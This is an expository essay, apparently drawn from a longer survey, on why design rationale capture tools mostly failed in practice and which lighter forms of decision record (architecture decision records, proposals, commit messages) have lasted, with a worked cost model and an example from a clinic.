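Sutcliffe and Ryan attributed much of the time spent on the notation to its novelty, and they thought the trainer might not have explained clearly how to break a question into smaller ones. They also found that QOC worked well for comparing trade-offs and that most of the group contributed something to the diagram. Longer training would surely have reduced the 31%, but a company would have to pay for that training too.

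In Buckingham Shum's studies, designers learning QOC had to manage four tasks at once: separating ideas that someone had expressed together, deciding what type each one was, giving it a short name, and linking it to the rest. Suppose the clinic manager had said, "We've got nobody to make calls, and texts are cheap anyway." Whoever records this in QOC has to split it into two reasons, turn them into criteria such as "little staff time" and "low cost", and link both criteria to both options. The manager mentioned only the staff time that calls require and the price of texts, so the recorder has to guess the other two links or interrupt her to ask.

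Supporters of the notations reply, reasonably, that having to separate and name ideas makes people think about them more carefully, so some of the effort of recording may actually go into designing better. The evidence for this is mixed. Buckingham Shum found that QOC both helped and hindered pairs of designers. Sutcliffe and Ryan cite a 1995 study by Jørgensen and Aboulafia in which students generally used QOC well and found it very useful for organizing and documenting their work, but less useful for communication and reflection. That result is slightly awkward for QOC because MacLean and colleagues had designed it largely to help people reason.

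A later experiment was more favorable. *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* tested the Rationale Capture Cycle, a method that helps software architects record their reasons while they design. Among the ten experienced architects who took part, those who used the method did better than those who did not, and better rationale went together with better designs. The correlation alone proves little, because a good architect will probably produce both a good design and good reasons for it. The comparison between the groups is stronger evidence, but with ten people, one or two unusually able architects could make a large difference.

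### Did the records help the people who had them?

In 1996, the Cambridge researchers found that designers at Rolls-Royce got most of the information they needed from colleagues and turned to documents only as a last resort. The designers spent about a quarter of their working day looking for information. A written record is most valuable once the colleague who could answer questions has left, and several experiments have tried to reproduce that situation.

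*An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents* (Karsenty, 1996) reports the most realistic trial. Six designers had to understand a mechanical design that was about nine months old, using documents that described the solution and the reasons for it. They asked 168 questions in total. Burge writes that the documents answered 41% of the questions about rationale. Sutcliffe and Ryan give the same 41% as a share of all the questions, which would mean that the documents answered about 69. If Burge is right, the number is lower.

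On either reading, the documents left most of the questions in that group unanswered, but they helped with questions about why the original designers had made a decision and what the alternatives were. Sutcliffe and Ryan explain that many of the other questions concerned things like the properties of the interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. An ordinary technical description might have answered these, but the designers reading the documents evidently needed both kinds of information to understand the design. Gruber and Russell had argued that no one can write notes that cover everything a later reader will ask, and Karsenty's result gives some idea of how much is left unanswered. The result comes from one project and six people, and 41% is still much better than nothing if the original designers have gone.

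Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, got a more encouraging result. Their technique assigns each goal *i* an importance *w*ᵢ and estimates how far an alternative *A* fulfills it, *f*ᵢ(*A*). The benefit of the alternative is then the sum

*B*(*A*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*A*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*A*).

When requirements change, designers update the importance of the goals, and when technology changes, they update how well the alternatives fulfill them. In the clinic, suppose "fewer missed appointments" has an importance of 5 and "little staff time" an importance of 4. Text messages fulfill these goals to degrees 3 and 5, so they score 5 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 35. Phone calls fulfill them to degrees 5 and 1, so they score 29. If the clinic hires a receptionist and the importance of staff time falls to 1, texts drop to 20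 and calls to 26, so calls now score higher.

In the experiment, fifty master's students in Rome worked on an imaginary hospital system whose requirements had changed after the original designers left. Each student revisited two decisions, one with its rationale and one with only the outcome. They then met in teams of five to agree on a combined set of decisions.

| | With rationale | Without rationale |
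|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Average time, individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Correct decisions, teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time, teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

The rationale helped people make better decisions by a statistically significant margin, but the differences in time were not significant. The figure for teams was 11%, compared with 64% for individuals, because each team had to settle five linked decisions at once. If a person has a 64% chance of getting one decision right, the chance of getting five right in a row is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. The analysis included only nine teams because Falessi and colleagues excluded one that had rounded off its times.

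The study's definition of a correct decision is a weakness. Falessi and colleagues counted the most popular answer as correct, after checking that they also considered it best. Half the students working on each decision had seen the same scores for the alternatives, so the scores could have produced some of the agreement. The researchers had also prepared the rationale and the changes in requirements themselves. This is a fair way to test whether a good record can help, but a working designer has to write the record without knowing which requirements will change.

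Students took an average of 17 minutes to document a decision and 3 minutes to update the document later. Whether this is worth the time depends on how often designers return to the decision. If they revisit one in ten, they spend 170 minutes documenting all ten to raise the chance of getting that one right from 64% to 86%. That would be worthwhile for a hospital's authentication system but not for the color of a button. The students had also received eleven hours of training, compared with twenty minutes for the designers at the gas jet seminar.

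Designers could save effort by recording less. Falessi and Cantone later helped run two more experiments, with a total of 75 students, to test which pieces of rationale people needed for different tasks. The value of a piece depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the reader's task. Keeping only the pieces that readers had needed at least half the time would cut the record to about half its full size. But designers would have to know in advance what people will use the record for, which is easier in an experiment than on a real project.

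An earlier experiment by Bratthall and colleagues used more experienced people and more realistic material. Seventeen participants from industry and universities worked out how to change two complex embedded systems (software that controls a device). On one system, people with access to the rationale were significantly faster and more accurate, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Falessi and colleagues note that the improvement was only partly statistically significant, and Bratthall's group called for more research.

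Bratthall's group had the rationale written after the systems were designed, and it still helped on one of them. This supports the view that a tidy reconstruction can be useful to maintainers.

Burge also tested her own system, SEURAT, with 20 subjects. SEURAT links rationale to a program's source code. None of these experiments was large, and the people who ran them had often developed the technique they were testing.

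The Cambridge group examined the narrower question of whether a record's format makes a difference. According to the introduction to a 2008 journal issue, *Special issue design rationale*, they gave aerospace trainees the same kind of information as either DRed charts or conventional reports and asked them questions about it. In Cambridge's own summary, people found information faster with the charts, and gave more complete answers when they had to search widely.

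This result seems to conflict with the experience at NCR, where the team had to turn its notes into prose for outsiders. The software may explain some of the difference, since DRed displayed the full text of every entry in a layout that its makers had refined with users. The readers' situations also differed. A trainee in an experiment has been asked to search for answers and will put up with an unfamiliar chart, whereas a manager who wants to know what happened at a meeting can ask for a summary. The Cambridge experiment also compared two kinds of record, so it doesn't show how much a record helps over having none.

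### In what sense they failed

"Mostly failed" is accurate as a description of adoption. Design teams never made a habit of entering their own rationale, which researchers in the 1980s had expected them to do. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who still believed in much of that vision, acknowledged in 2005 that systematic rationale management was not common practice in software engineering. At NCR the practice hardly spread beyond one team, and QuestMap went off the market. The description applies to semi-formal systems like these, not to later, simpler forms such as architecture decision records, which are short text files that each state one decision.

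It is harder to say how many individual systems failed, because so many left no evidence. Some approaches without a published evaluation may have done badly in trials that nobody wrote up. Others may never have had a user outside the laboratory, which is common for research software and is weak evidence about whether the idea was good.

Unpublished trials probably make the published record look too favorable. Researchers are more likely to write a paper when their system helps a company than when its users stop after a month. Sutcliffe and Ryan would have reported much less discouraging results if they had not gone back eight months later. Successes can also go unpublished, because companies have little reason to write about an internal practice that works well. Rolls-Royce's use of DRed is so well documented partly because a university wanted credit for it. Still, a software company with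 many satisfied customers would normally publicize them, so hidden successes are unlikely to outnumber hidden failures.

Although rationale capture mostly failed, rationale can still help the people who receive it. Falessi's students made better decisions with it, and Bratthall's participants did better with it on one of their two systems. These experiments show that a suitable record can help a newcomer change a design. They are much weaker evidence that designers with a deadline will write a suitable record, and the questions left unanswered in Karsenty's study suggest that designers often leave out what the reader needs.

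Rolls-Royce got working engineers to draw these charts on a large scale, so it is also wrong to say that nobody could. It had support from senior management, software that its designers had helped to shape, and work in which the charts were immediately useful. But the evidence for that success is mostly about people making charts and using them on the problem at hand. Cambridge's account gives no figure for how often engineers opened an old chart to find out why a stranger had made a design choice.

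## Why did designers not write their reasons down?

The accident investigators at Rolls-Royce drew charts they needed at their own next meeting. Most rationale systems instead required designers to interrupt their work to write entries that might someday help someone they would never meet. Jonathan Grudin, who studied how people use computers at work, had seen other kinds of office software fail because the people who did the extra work were not the ones who benefited.

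### The writer pays and somebody else benefits

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) examined software for groups (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work). His simplest example is a program that schedules meetings. The person calling the meeting lists who should come, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. This saves the caller, usually a manager, some trouble. But it works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar, and at the time mainly managers with secretaries did. Most of their subordinates' calendars would be empty, so the program would treat them as free all day and book meetings they couldn't attend.

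Grudin also explained why companies kept paying for such software. Managers decide what to develop, and they easily see how a scheduler would help a manager but tend to overlook the extra work it makes for other people. A head of engineering considering a rationale system is in much the same position, because she has seen projects stall after somebody left but will not be the one typing in issues and arguments.

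Applied to design rationale, the argument is that recording reasons takes effort from designers when their design work is most pressing, while most of the benefit goes to other people, such as maintainers and newcomers. *Evaluating Opportunities for Design Capture* (Grudin, 1996), a chapter specifically about rationale, adds that many projects end before anyone benefits. If a company cancels a product, nobody will maintain it, and the hours its designers spent on the record are wasted. A designer who accepts all this can believe that records are valuable and still not write any.

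The effort takes up the designer's time and can also delay the product. Horner and Atwood cite Grudin's point that a team that spends a long time exploring and recording its alternatives may miss its chance to sell the product at all.

Grudin doubted that managers could usually solve this problem by making recording compulsory. A company that installs a new computer system will retrain people and rewrite their jobs, but it won't do so for each new program. He did report one case in which people started using a voice messaging system only after the receptionists they preferred were gone. Rolls-Royce did something a little similar when it let DRed charts replace part of the written report. Grudin preferred to make sure that everyone who has to do the work benefits from it directly.

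Burge replied that part of Grudin's argument about rationale was speculation. Somebody would have to count how many projects are cancelled early and find out who would have read their records. She also had some evidence against Grudin's second premise. The 36 software developers she surveyed expected to use rationale mostly during design. If they are right, the reader is often the writer a few weeks later, or a close colleague, and recording rationale is more worthwhile for the writer than Grudin thought. However, the developers were predicting their own behavior, and people often overestimate how much they will consult their notes. Even if a team does use a record during design, it may help the writer's colleagues more than the writer.

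Experiments do little to settle this question because, as Grudin pointed out, researchers can hardly reproduce a working group's motives and politics in a laboratory.

### When is a record worth making?

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *V* be the expected net value, in minutes, of recording the reasons for one decision:

*V* = *q*(*f*·*b* − *w*·*h*) − *c* − *m*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
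|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that somebody later needs the record | To find |
| *f* | Chance that it answers their question correctly | 0.41 |
| *b* | Time a correct answer saves | 240 minutes |
| *w* | Chance that it misleads them | 0 |
| *h* | Time they lose if it does | Not needed while *w* is 0 |
| *c* | Time to write the record | 10 minutes |
| *m* | Time to keep it up to date | 0 |

These values are only illustrative. The 0.41 is the share of questions that the documents in Karsenty's study answered, and the rest are invented. With these values, a record that somebody needs saves an average of 0.41 × 240 = 98.4 minutes. Recording therefore saves time overall only if *q* is greater than 10 ÷ 98.4, or about 10%.

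The example's assumptions are optimistic about recording. If a record takes 17 minutes, the average for Falessi's students, the threshold rises to about 17%. If the record takes 10 minutes but has a one in ten chance of misleading its reader and wasting 240 minutes, the threshold is about 13%. Cancelled projects lower *q*. Suppose people would later question 16% of the decisions in any project that survives, but half of all projects are cancelled. Then *q* is 8%, and each ten-minute record saves just under eight minutes on average.

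Even a record that is clearly worth making may not be worth it to the person who has to write it. Suppose *q* is 30%. The record then saves 29.5 minutes on average and takes 10 to write, for a net gain of 19.5 minutes. But suppose also that the designer who wrote the record is the person who needs it only one time in five. Her own expected saving is 5.9 minutes, so she loses about 4 minutes and other people gain nearly 24. Over fifty decisions, she loses more than three hours and saves the others about twenty. Her employer should want her to write the records, but she has no selfish reason to unless her employer rewards her for it.

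With these numbers, recording would be worth the effort for the designer herself if she were the eventual reader at least a third of the time. So Burge's finding matters a good deal. A designer who expects to return to her own reasons next month may well exceed that share, but one who hands the product to a maintenance team and moves on will fall far below it.

The model also counts everyone's minutes equally, which companies don't do. Grudin imagined a program that takes an hour a week from every member of a group and saves one person an hour. He asked whether such an absurd-sounding program would still be absurd if that person were the vice president for research and development. Deadlines, by contrast, make a record harder to justify. If a minute in the week before a product ships is worth three minutes a year later, the ten-minute record counts as thirty minutes, and *q* has to be above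 30%.

Designers would have a better chance of writing something useful if they recorded only the decisions that somebody is likely to question, but they get little practice at guessing which ones those are. Horner and Atwood point out that a rationale system can confirm that it has stored an entry, but not that the entry was useful. Whoever finds out may not read the entry for years, and may have no reason to tell the designer.

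### Why the writing itself is hard

Recording reasons may be harder than other chores that take the same ten minutes. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) argue from their experience of building and testing interactive systems that people are often unwilling or unable to make the structure and content of their work explicit, so they reject software that insists on it or find a way around it. Shipman and Marshall attribute this to four difficulties, all of which apply to design rationale.

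One is *cognitive overhead*, the extra thinking that a formal scheme requires on top of the work itself. In the gas jet seminar, for example, nearly a third of the discussion was about the notation. Grudin mentions a similar case, in which a group rejected The Coordinator, a program for exchanging messages at work. Two researchers who studied the rejection blamed the effort of learning to use the program.

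Designers may never have a good time to do this extra thinking. Horner and Atwood observe that designers see little need to write anything down when work is routine. When something goes wrong, the reasons become much more interesting, but they need all their attention for the problem.

Some of what designers know is *tacit*, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words. An experienced engineer may look at a drawing and feel sure that a joint will crack. If she has to record on a form which criterion the joint fails, she may leave the field blank or pick the closest answer that sounds reasonable, and a later reader will take that answer for her reason. She might explain more to a colleague. But Horner and Atwood warn that this also takes effort, and that it tends to bring out only what matters to the problem at hand, which may not be what a later reader wants to know.

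They also describe reasons that people convey by saying nothing. A manager asks anyone who knows a certain programming language to get in touch, and infers from the others' silence that they don't know it, though some may have been too busy to reply. Someone who disagrees with a proposal may keep quiet to avoid an argument, and an IBIS map of the meeting would then show a position with no objections.

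*Premature structure* results when people have to organize ideas before they understand them. If the staff of the invented clinic began an IBIS record with the issue "How should we remind patients?", they would put texts, phone calls and letters under it. If the real problem then turned out to be the late morning bus, somebody would have to rebuild the whole outline around a different question. People who have done this once will probably write nothing until they are sure of the structure, and by then they will have forgotten many of the reasons. Hooey and Foyle (2007), in *Requirements for a Design Rationale Capture Tool to Support NASA's Complex Systems*, add that a badly designed tool can make a record look complete when it isn't. In that case, people may never notice that they have the wrong question.

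The fourth difficulty is that a structure may suit *only one situation*. While choosing between texts and calls, the clinic manager might sort her reasons by cost. A nurse checking whether the plan is safe would want them sorted by type of patient, and an investigator would want them sorted by date. The manager can't be expected to know which arrangement somebody will need in three years.

### Writing first and organizing later

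Shipman and Marshall think every computer system needs some formal structure, but they want software designers to demand only as much as suits the user's situation. Their main remedy is *incremental formalization*, in which people write notes freely at first and add structure later, when they need it. Software can help by suggesting types and links, or by using structure that people have created without declaring it. For instance, if someone keeps lining up certain notes in a column, a program could offer to treat them as a list. They also recommend that a system's developers and users agree on what the structure is for.

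According to the model, this could be a large improvement. Suppose the ten-minute record consists of two minutes of writing and eight minutes of sorting and linking. If people sort and link a record only when somebody needs it, they spend two minutes on every decision and eight more on a few. With the other example values unchanged, recording is worthwhile if *q*(98.4 − 8) is greater than 2, so *q* must be above about 2% instead of 10%. Even if rough notes answered only half as many questions as tidy ones, the threshold would be about 5%.

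Incremental formalization also moves most of the work to the person who benefits from it. If the maintainer sorts the notes, she already knows her question and can skip the notes that have nothing to do with it.

But the reader first has to find the notes and then understand them. Horner and Atwood warn that making a record easier for designers to write often just shifts the work to readers. Free text is quick to write but hard to search. If searching takes too much work, readers will stop looking, and designers will stop writing once they notice. Grudin had described the same trade-off in voice messages. Speaking is faster than typing, but listening is slower than reading, and the listener can't skim. A designer can write "went with the second one, Dave's reason" in two minutes, but the note is useless to readers after Dave has left.

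The later step may also never happen. If it falls to the original designer, she will have another project by then, and she will again face the problem Grudin described, because she would be organizing her notes for a stranger's benefit rather than her own.

*Rationale as a By-Product*, a chapter on lightweight methods, goes further and gives clear priority to saving the time and effort of the people who hold the rationale. Its approach is to choose occasions when people are already explaining themselves, record large amounts of data with specially made software, and index the recording so that others can find the small part that contains reasons. Somebody still has to build the software and prepare for each occasion, but this work no longer falls to a designer with a deadline.

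### What architects said was stopping them

For *A survey of architecture design rationale* (2006), Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues questioned software architects and designers, who decide on the overall structure of a program. They invited their own industry contacts and their universities' current and former students, who forwarded the invitation to others. Of the 547 people invited, 127 replied, and 81 gave complete answers and had enough experience to be included. These 81 had worked in information technology for 17 years on average.

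These people did not need persuading that rationale matters. About 85% rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for importance in justifying their choices. Asked why they did not document it, they could choose more than one answer:

| Reason for not documenting rationale | Architects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No time or budget | 49 | 60.5% |
| No standards to follow | 34 | 42% |
| No suitable tool | 24 | 29.6% |
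| Not useful | 8 | 9.9% |
| Not aware of the need | 4 | 4.9% |

This is roughly what Grudin's argument would predict. Few of the architects thought documentation was useless, but most could not find the time for it, which suggests that neither they nor their managers gave it much priority. The second answer is a little more hopeful, because some of the 34 architects with no standards to follow might have written more if somebody had told them what to write. By their own account, better rationale software would have mattered less, although none of those who listed their tools mentioned gIBIS or anything like it. They used word processors, spreadsheets, drawing programs and their companies' own templates.

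Of the architects, 63% also said that they documented their rationale completely, but this doesn't fit their other answers. Only 43% often documented the designs they had discarded, and fewer than half often recorded the trade-offs between alternatives. Many of them probably meant that they filled in every section of their company's design document. Nobody checked the documents, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that people with a good opinion of rationale may have been more likely to reply.

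The survey compares which types of reason the architects thought important, which they used, and which they wrote down. The table gives the share who answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for seven of the nine types.

| Type of reason | Important | Often used | Often documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 74% | 64% | 79% |
| Benefits of the design | 90% | 85% | 69% |
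| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 64% | 49% |
| Confidence that the design will work | 85% | 85% | 47% |
| Confidence that the team can build it | 77% | 77% | 40% |
| Weaknesses of the design | 62% | 56% | 36% |

Lack of time would explain why designers document less of their reasoning than they use, but not why they leave out weaknesses so much more often than benefits, since a weakness takes no longer to write down. Tang and colleagues suspected that designers tend to report good news, perhaps unconsciously.

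Self-protection would explain the pattern too. A recorded constraint or assumption helps excuse the designer if the product fails, because it shows that the budget was fixed or that somebody had promised clean data, whereas a recorded weakness shows that she knew about the problem and went ahead. This may be why assumptions are the only type in the table that architects document more often than they use. Another possible explanation is that company templates probably have a heading for assumptions and none for doubts. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. None of the five reasons it listed for not documenting was about blame or secrecy, although the reasons respondents added themselves included the fear of setting off a long cycle of design review.

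### Reasons that people prefer not to record

Horner and Atwood treat deliberate omission as a separate problem. People who get their work done by ignoring an official procedure will not want to describe how they did it. Policymakers may have political reasons that their opponents could use against them, and companies don't want competitors to learn how they think. Many designers would rather not have strangers second-guess their reasoning after the result is known. If the clinic's manager had cut the receptionist's job herself, against the doctors' advice, she would be much less likely to write that the clinic had nobody to make calls.

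Designers may also want to keep what they know to themselves. Hooey and Foyle interviewed experienced designers from NASA and industry and read designers' logbooks and emails from earlier projects. They concluded that a capture tool needs private, password-protected areas, partly because designers wanted to keep ownership of ideas that might go unused in the current project but could be used in another. They also describe design knowledge that "goes with the employee" when someone leaves. NASA loses that knowledge, but being the only person who has it can give an employee some job security, since an organization will be more reluctant to dismiss them. Horner and Atwood note that it is hard to reward people for sharing what they know, because often nobody can tell which ideas made a product succeed.

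Privacy features deal with only part of this. A locked notebook may encourage a designer to write down her doubts, and she may benefit from rereading them, but her notes don't help the maintainer until the designer unlocks it.

General Motors is an extreme case of employees not writing things down for fear of legal trouble. For years the company sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, the problem went on for 11 years before anyone acted, and the recall covered about 2.6 million cars. Former US attorney Anton Valukas led an inquiry in 2014. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his finding that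 a number of employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

When employees did write, they had guidance on which words to avoid. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* lists some of the replacements, such as "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect". For a long time, staff treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience and did not connect the switch with the airbags. We can't blame the vocabulary for that, since engineers can also misunderstand a fault described in plain English. But a later reader searching the files for safety defects would have had trouble finding this one.

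The inquiry also gives some idea of how much work missing reasons can make for other people. Valukas's team reviewed more than 41 million documents and held over 350 interviews with more than 230 people. They found that the switch had passed through what Valukas called "an astonishing number of committees", but very little of General Motors' paperwork showed who had made the decisions, and the team could not work it out.

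In the model's terms, these employees faced a burden that didn't depend on how long a note took to write. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 1% chance that a candid note will lead to 100 hours of questioning by lawyers. That is an expected loss of one hour, all of it her own time, and six times the ten minutes in the example. The expected loss would be the same even if a machine took the note for her.

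## Why did most records decay, and which forms lasted?

Some designers wrote their reasons down, but many of their records were of little use by the time anyone needed them. A record decays when it loses value because the design has changed, people have forgotten the record's context, or nobody can find it. A record may also have little value from the start because it answers questions that no reader asks.

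### How a record loses its value

People often change a design without updating the record. Suppose a clinic manager writes that text reminders go out 48 hours before appointments because patients need two days to rebook. A year later, somebody changes the setting to 24 hours without updating the note, so readers find an explanation for a schedule the clinic no longer uses.

In software, researchers can measure part of this problem by searching a project's documentation for the names of pieces of code that no longer exist. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) searched more than 3,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and found that most had contained at least one such reference at some point. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023) reports that the same research found one in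 more than a quarter of GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects. The problem is probably more widespread than these figures show, because a search for deleted names misses explanations that have become wrong in other ways. The 2022 study suggests that developers often don't realize that a change to the code has made a document obsolete.

An outdated record can be worse than none. Suppose a record had a 41% chance of saving its reader 240 minutes when it was new, but half of its correct answers have since become wrong, and each wrong answer wastes 240 minutes. The expected saving is 0.205 × 240 − 0.205 × 240 = 0, so the record saves no time on average, however many people consult it. Readers who check old entries before relying on them will lose less, but checking takes time.

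Even if the design stays the same, people may forget the circumstances that made an entry meaningful. A reader learns very little from "too expensive" once nobody remembers the budget. Horner and Atwood suggest noting where a discussion took place, who was there and what their roles were, so that later readers can work out why certain points came up. For instance, if only accountants attended, that would explain why nobody raised a medical objection. Even readers who understand an old reason may not know whether it applies to their own problem, because no two design problems are quite the same.

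Readers also have to find the record, and free text is harder to search. The manager's successor could search a folder of meeting notes for "staff" and miss the entry that reads "nobody free to ring round", whereas a notation like Lee's DRL would let her list every decision that depended on staff time. But the meeting notes would have taken far less work to write.

Better search software would solve only part of this problem. Horner and Atwood, drawing on Belkin's work on information retrieval, point out that people often can't specify what they need and know only that they don't understand something. The new manager will search for "phone calls" only if she thinks the clinic might once have considered making them.

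Writers can't reliably predict what readers will want to know. Horner and Atwood argue that relevance depends on the reader's situation, which may not exist yet when the designer is writing. They cite Kidd's finding that knowledge workers make little use of filed information because they can't say in advance when or how they will use it.

Horner and Atwood report that the designers in Karsenty's study asked about rationale more than anything else, and that the documents, although they recorded reasons, left many questions unanswered partly because their writers had omitted the relevant questions, options or criteria.

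### Forms that programmers still use

Semi-formal notations never became common, but programmers still use several simpler kinds of record. None of these requires the writer to sort reasons into types and link them.

| Form | Cost to the writer | Connection to what it explains | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture decision record | A page or two per major decision, plus later updates | A separate file stored with the code | The team changes the design without opening the file |
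| Commit message | From a few words to several paragraphs per change | Stored permanently with that change | The reason lapses, or a link in the message stops working |
| Code comment | A line or two, plus a check whenever the code changes | Next to the code, in the same file | Somebody edits the code and leaves the comment |
| Written proposal | A long document and a discussion | Often only a reference in the code or documentation | The finished product departs from the proposal |

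### Architecture decision records

Michael Nygard, a software developer, gave architecture decision records their name in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He thought that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, whereas small ones at least have a chance. He also worried that newcomers who didn't know the reason for an old decision might accept it blindly, even if circumstances had changed, or reverse it blindly and damage something they didn't know it protected.

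The format has five parts. If the clinic manager used it for her reminders, the record might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 7. Remind patients by text message only |
| Context | Patients miss too many appointments. Nobody on the staff has time to make phone calls. Some patients have no mobile phone. |
| Decision | We will send a text message 48 hours before each appointment. We will not telephone. |
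| Status | Accepted |
| Consequences | Reminders will take almost no staff time. Patients without a mobile phone will not get one. |

If the clinic later hires a receptionist and brings back the calls, the manager writes a new record, perhaps number 12, and marks number 7 as superseded by it. She keeps number 7 because readers may still want to know why the clinic stopped the calls.

The last part of the format is useful because Nygard wanted writers to list every consequence, including the bad ones. Most of the architects surveyed by Tang and colleagues did not often document those. But the manager could still fail to think of the patients without mobile phones, or know about them and leave them out.

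This simplicity limits what the format can capture. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) attributes the format's popularity to how easily teams can adopt it, but considers it less expressive than earlier, richer templates for decisions of medium or high complexity. Nygard's version has no separate heading for rejected options, for example. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that decision records also have no place for the authority or rule that settled the matter, or for how somebody could challenge the result. The clinic's record uses "we" without showing whether the doctors agreed.

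Nygard's evidence was slight. His company had used the format on a few projects for about three months. Six to ten developers had rotated through those projects, and all of them said they appreciated the context the records gave. For *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (2023), Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues searched GitHub and found that few projects used decision records, though the number was rising every year. About half of the projects that used them had only one to five records.

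According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), Buchgeher's group searched for text files that contained the word "decision" and whose names or folders included a term such as "adr" or "design". They removed false matches by hand, which left 921 projects. This search would have missed any team that kept its decisions on a separate website, and it did not cover companies' private code.

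*Context Matters* (2026) takes the small collections as a sign that many teams gave up after a trial, and adds that where teams kept their records going, several people usually shared the work. Abandonment is a likely explanation for many of the small collections, but a count of files can't establish it. A small program may have only four decisions worth a page each, and a new project hasn't had time to make many. To confirm abandonment, someone would have to find major decisions that these teams later made but didn't record.

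de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, studied the same 921 projects and counted 5,800 records, an average of about six per project. About 63% of the records had the status "accepted" or an equivalent from the moment somebody added them. De Santana Junior and colleagues conclude that these records bypassed the deliberation that the format is meant to capture. That may be too harsh, since a team can argue for a week and write up the result afterwards. But it does suggest that most of these records are write-ups of decisions that people had already made, which gives their authors an opportunity to tidy up the reasons.

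The same study found mostly small correlations between the use of decision records and measures of a project's quality, such as how quickly its developers resolve reported problems. These correlations are weak evidence either way about whether the records help, because the records are mainly meant to help puzzled newcomers, and a project's average speed is a poor measure of that.

Decision records have lasted in the sense that programmers still start new collections fifteen years after Nygard's article. Presenters at a session hosted by Agile Alliance, an organization for software developers, gave three reasons why few teams write decisions down: documentation seems too heavyweight, it is out of sight, and developers don't know what to document. A one-page form in the same folder as the code helps with all three problems. But somebody still has to choose to write it, and few projects have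 got far beyond their first handful of records.

### Written proposals

A decision record usually takes a page or two, but some projects ask for a much longer document before a major change. Anyone who wants to change the programming language Python, for instance, writes a Python Enhancement Proposal, and the standard template has headings for the rationale and for rejected ideas. This is a lot of work, but the author has an immediate reason to do it, because the people who decide on the change will read the proposal first. Grudin's objection that the writer does the work and somebody else benefits is much weaker here.

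The same incentive affects the content, since someone who wants a proposal to succeed will explain its advantages thoroughly but may be less eager to describe its faults. Opponents can describe those in the discussion, and much of the reasoning may remain there too. Sharma and colleagues searched the Python project's email archives to extract the reasons for decisions about its proposals. A proposal also covers only what its author planned, so it won't explain compromises programmers made while implementing it.

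### Commit messages

Programmers write far more commit messages than proposals or decision records. Most programmers use a version control system, which keeps the history of a project's code. Each saved set of changes is a *commit*, and the note attached to it is a *commit message*. Git, the most widely used of these systems, prompts for a message with every commit, which reminds the programmer to record her reasons while they are still fresh. But she can still enter a message that gives no reasons, such as "minor changes".

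In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked whether each of 1,597 commit messages from five popular Java projects described what had changed and why.

| Content of the message | Average share |
|---|---|
| What changed and why | 56% |
| What changed, but not why | 28% |
| Why, but not what changed | 12% |
| Neither | 4% |

About a third of the messages therefore gave no reason, including one that read "Kent & Erich patch swallowing in Merlin". The share of complete messages ranged from about 42% to 82% across the projects. Tian and colleagues also surveyed 30 experienced contributors, and about 93% thought that a message should contain both the change and the reason. Like the architects surveyed by Tang and colleagues, programmers evidently value reasons more consistently than they write them down.

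These figures are probably better than average. Tian and colleagues chose active, popular projects because they expected to find some good messages there, and they did not penalize a message for leaving out an obvious reason, such as why a spelling mistake was fixed. They also cite an earlier study of more than 23,000 projects in which about 14% of messages were empty and another 66% contained only a few words.

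Programmers working on the Linux kernel do much better at recording their reasons. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) labeled the sentences in 366 commit messages for the part of the kernel that shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. They found that 98.9% of the messages had at least one sentence that gave a reason. On average, about 61% of a message's sentences gave one, and this share stayed fairly steady from 2005 to 2022.

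The 98.9% figure doesn't mean that nearly every message contains a useful explanation. The researchers chose this component because they expected its messages to be unusually good, and they counted even a sentence containing "fix" or "cleanup" as giving a reason, since it implies that something was wrong. Three people labeled the sentences, and if they could not agree, the final label included everyone's answers.

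The figure is also high in other parts of Linux. *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) examined four of them using software trained on these labels. The software found reasons in 85% to 94% of the commits in each part, though one part had only 15 commits.

Linux contributors have a strong incentive to explain their changes. The project's guidelines encourage them to describe the motivation for each change and its effect on the kernel, and maintainers decide whether to accept the change. If maintainers can't tell why it is necessary, they may ask questions or reject it. As with the accident charts at Rolls-Royce, the first reader needs the explanation right away, and it may also help a stranger ten years later without extra work by the writer.

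Commit messages often explain little of the reasoning behind a change. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, examined 63 commits from the projects that Tian's group had studied. The messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for the change and the alternatives to it appeared more often in issue reports, where people describe problems, or in pull requests, where they propose and discuss changes.

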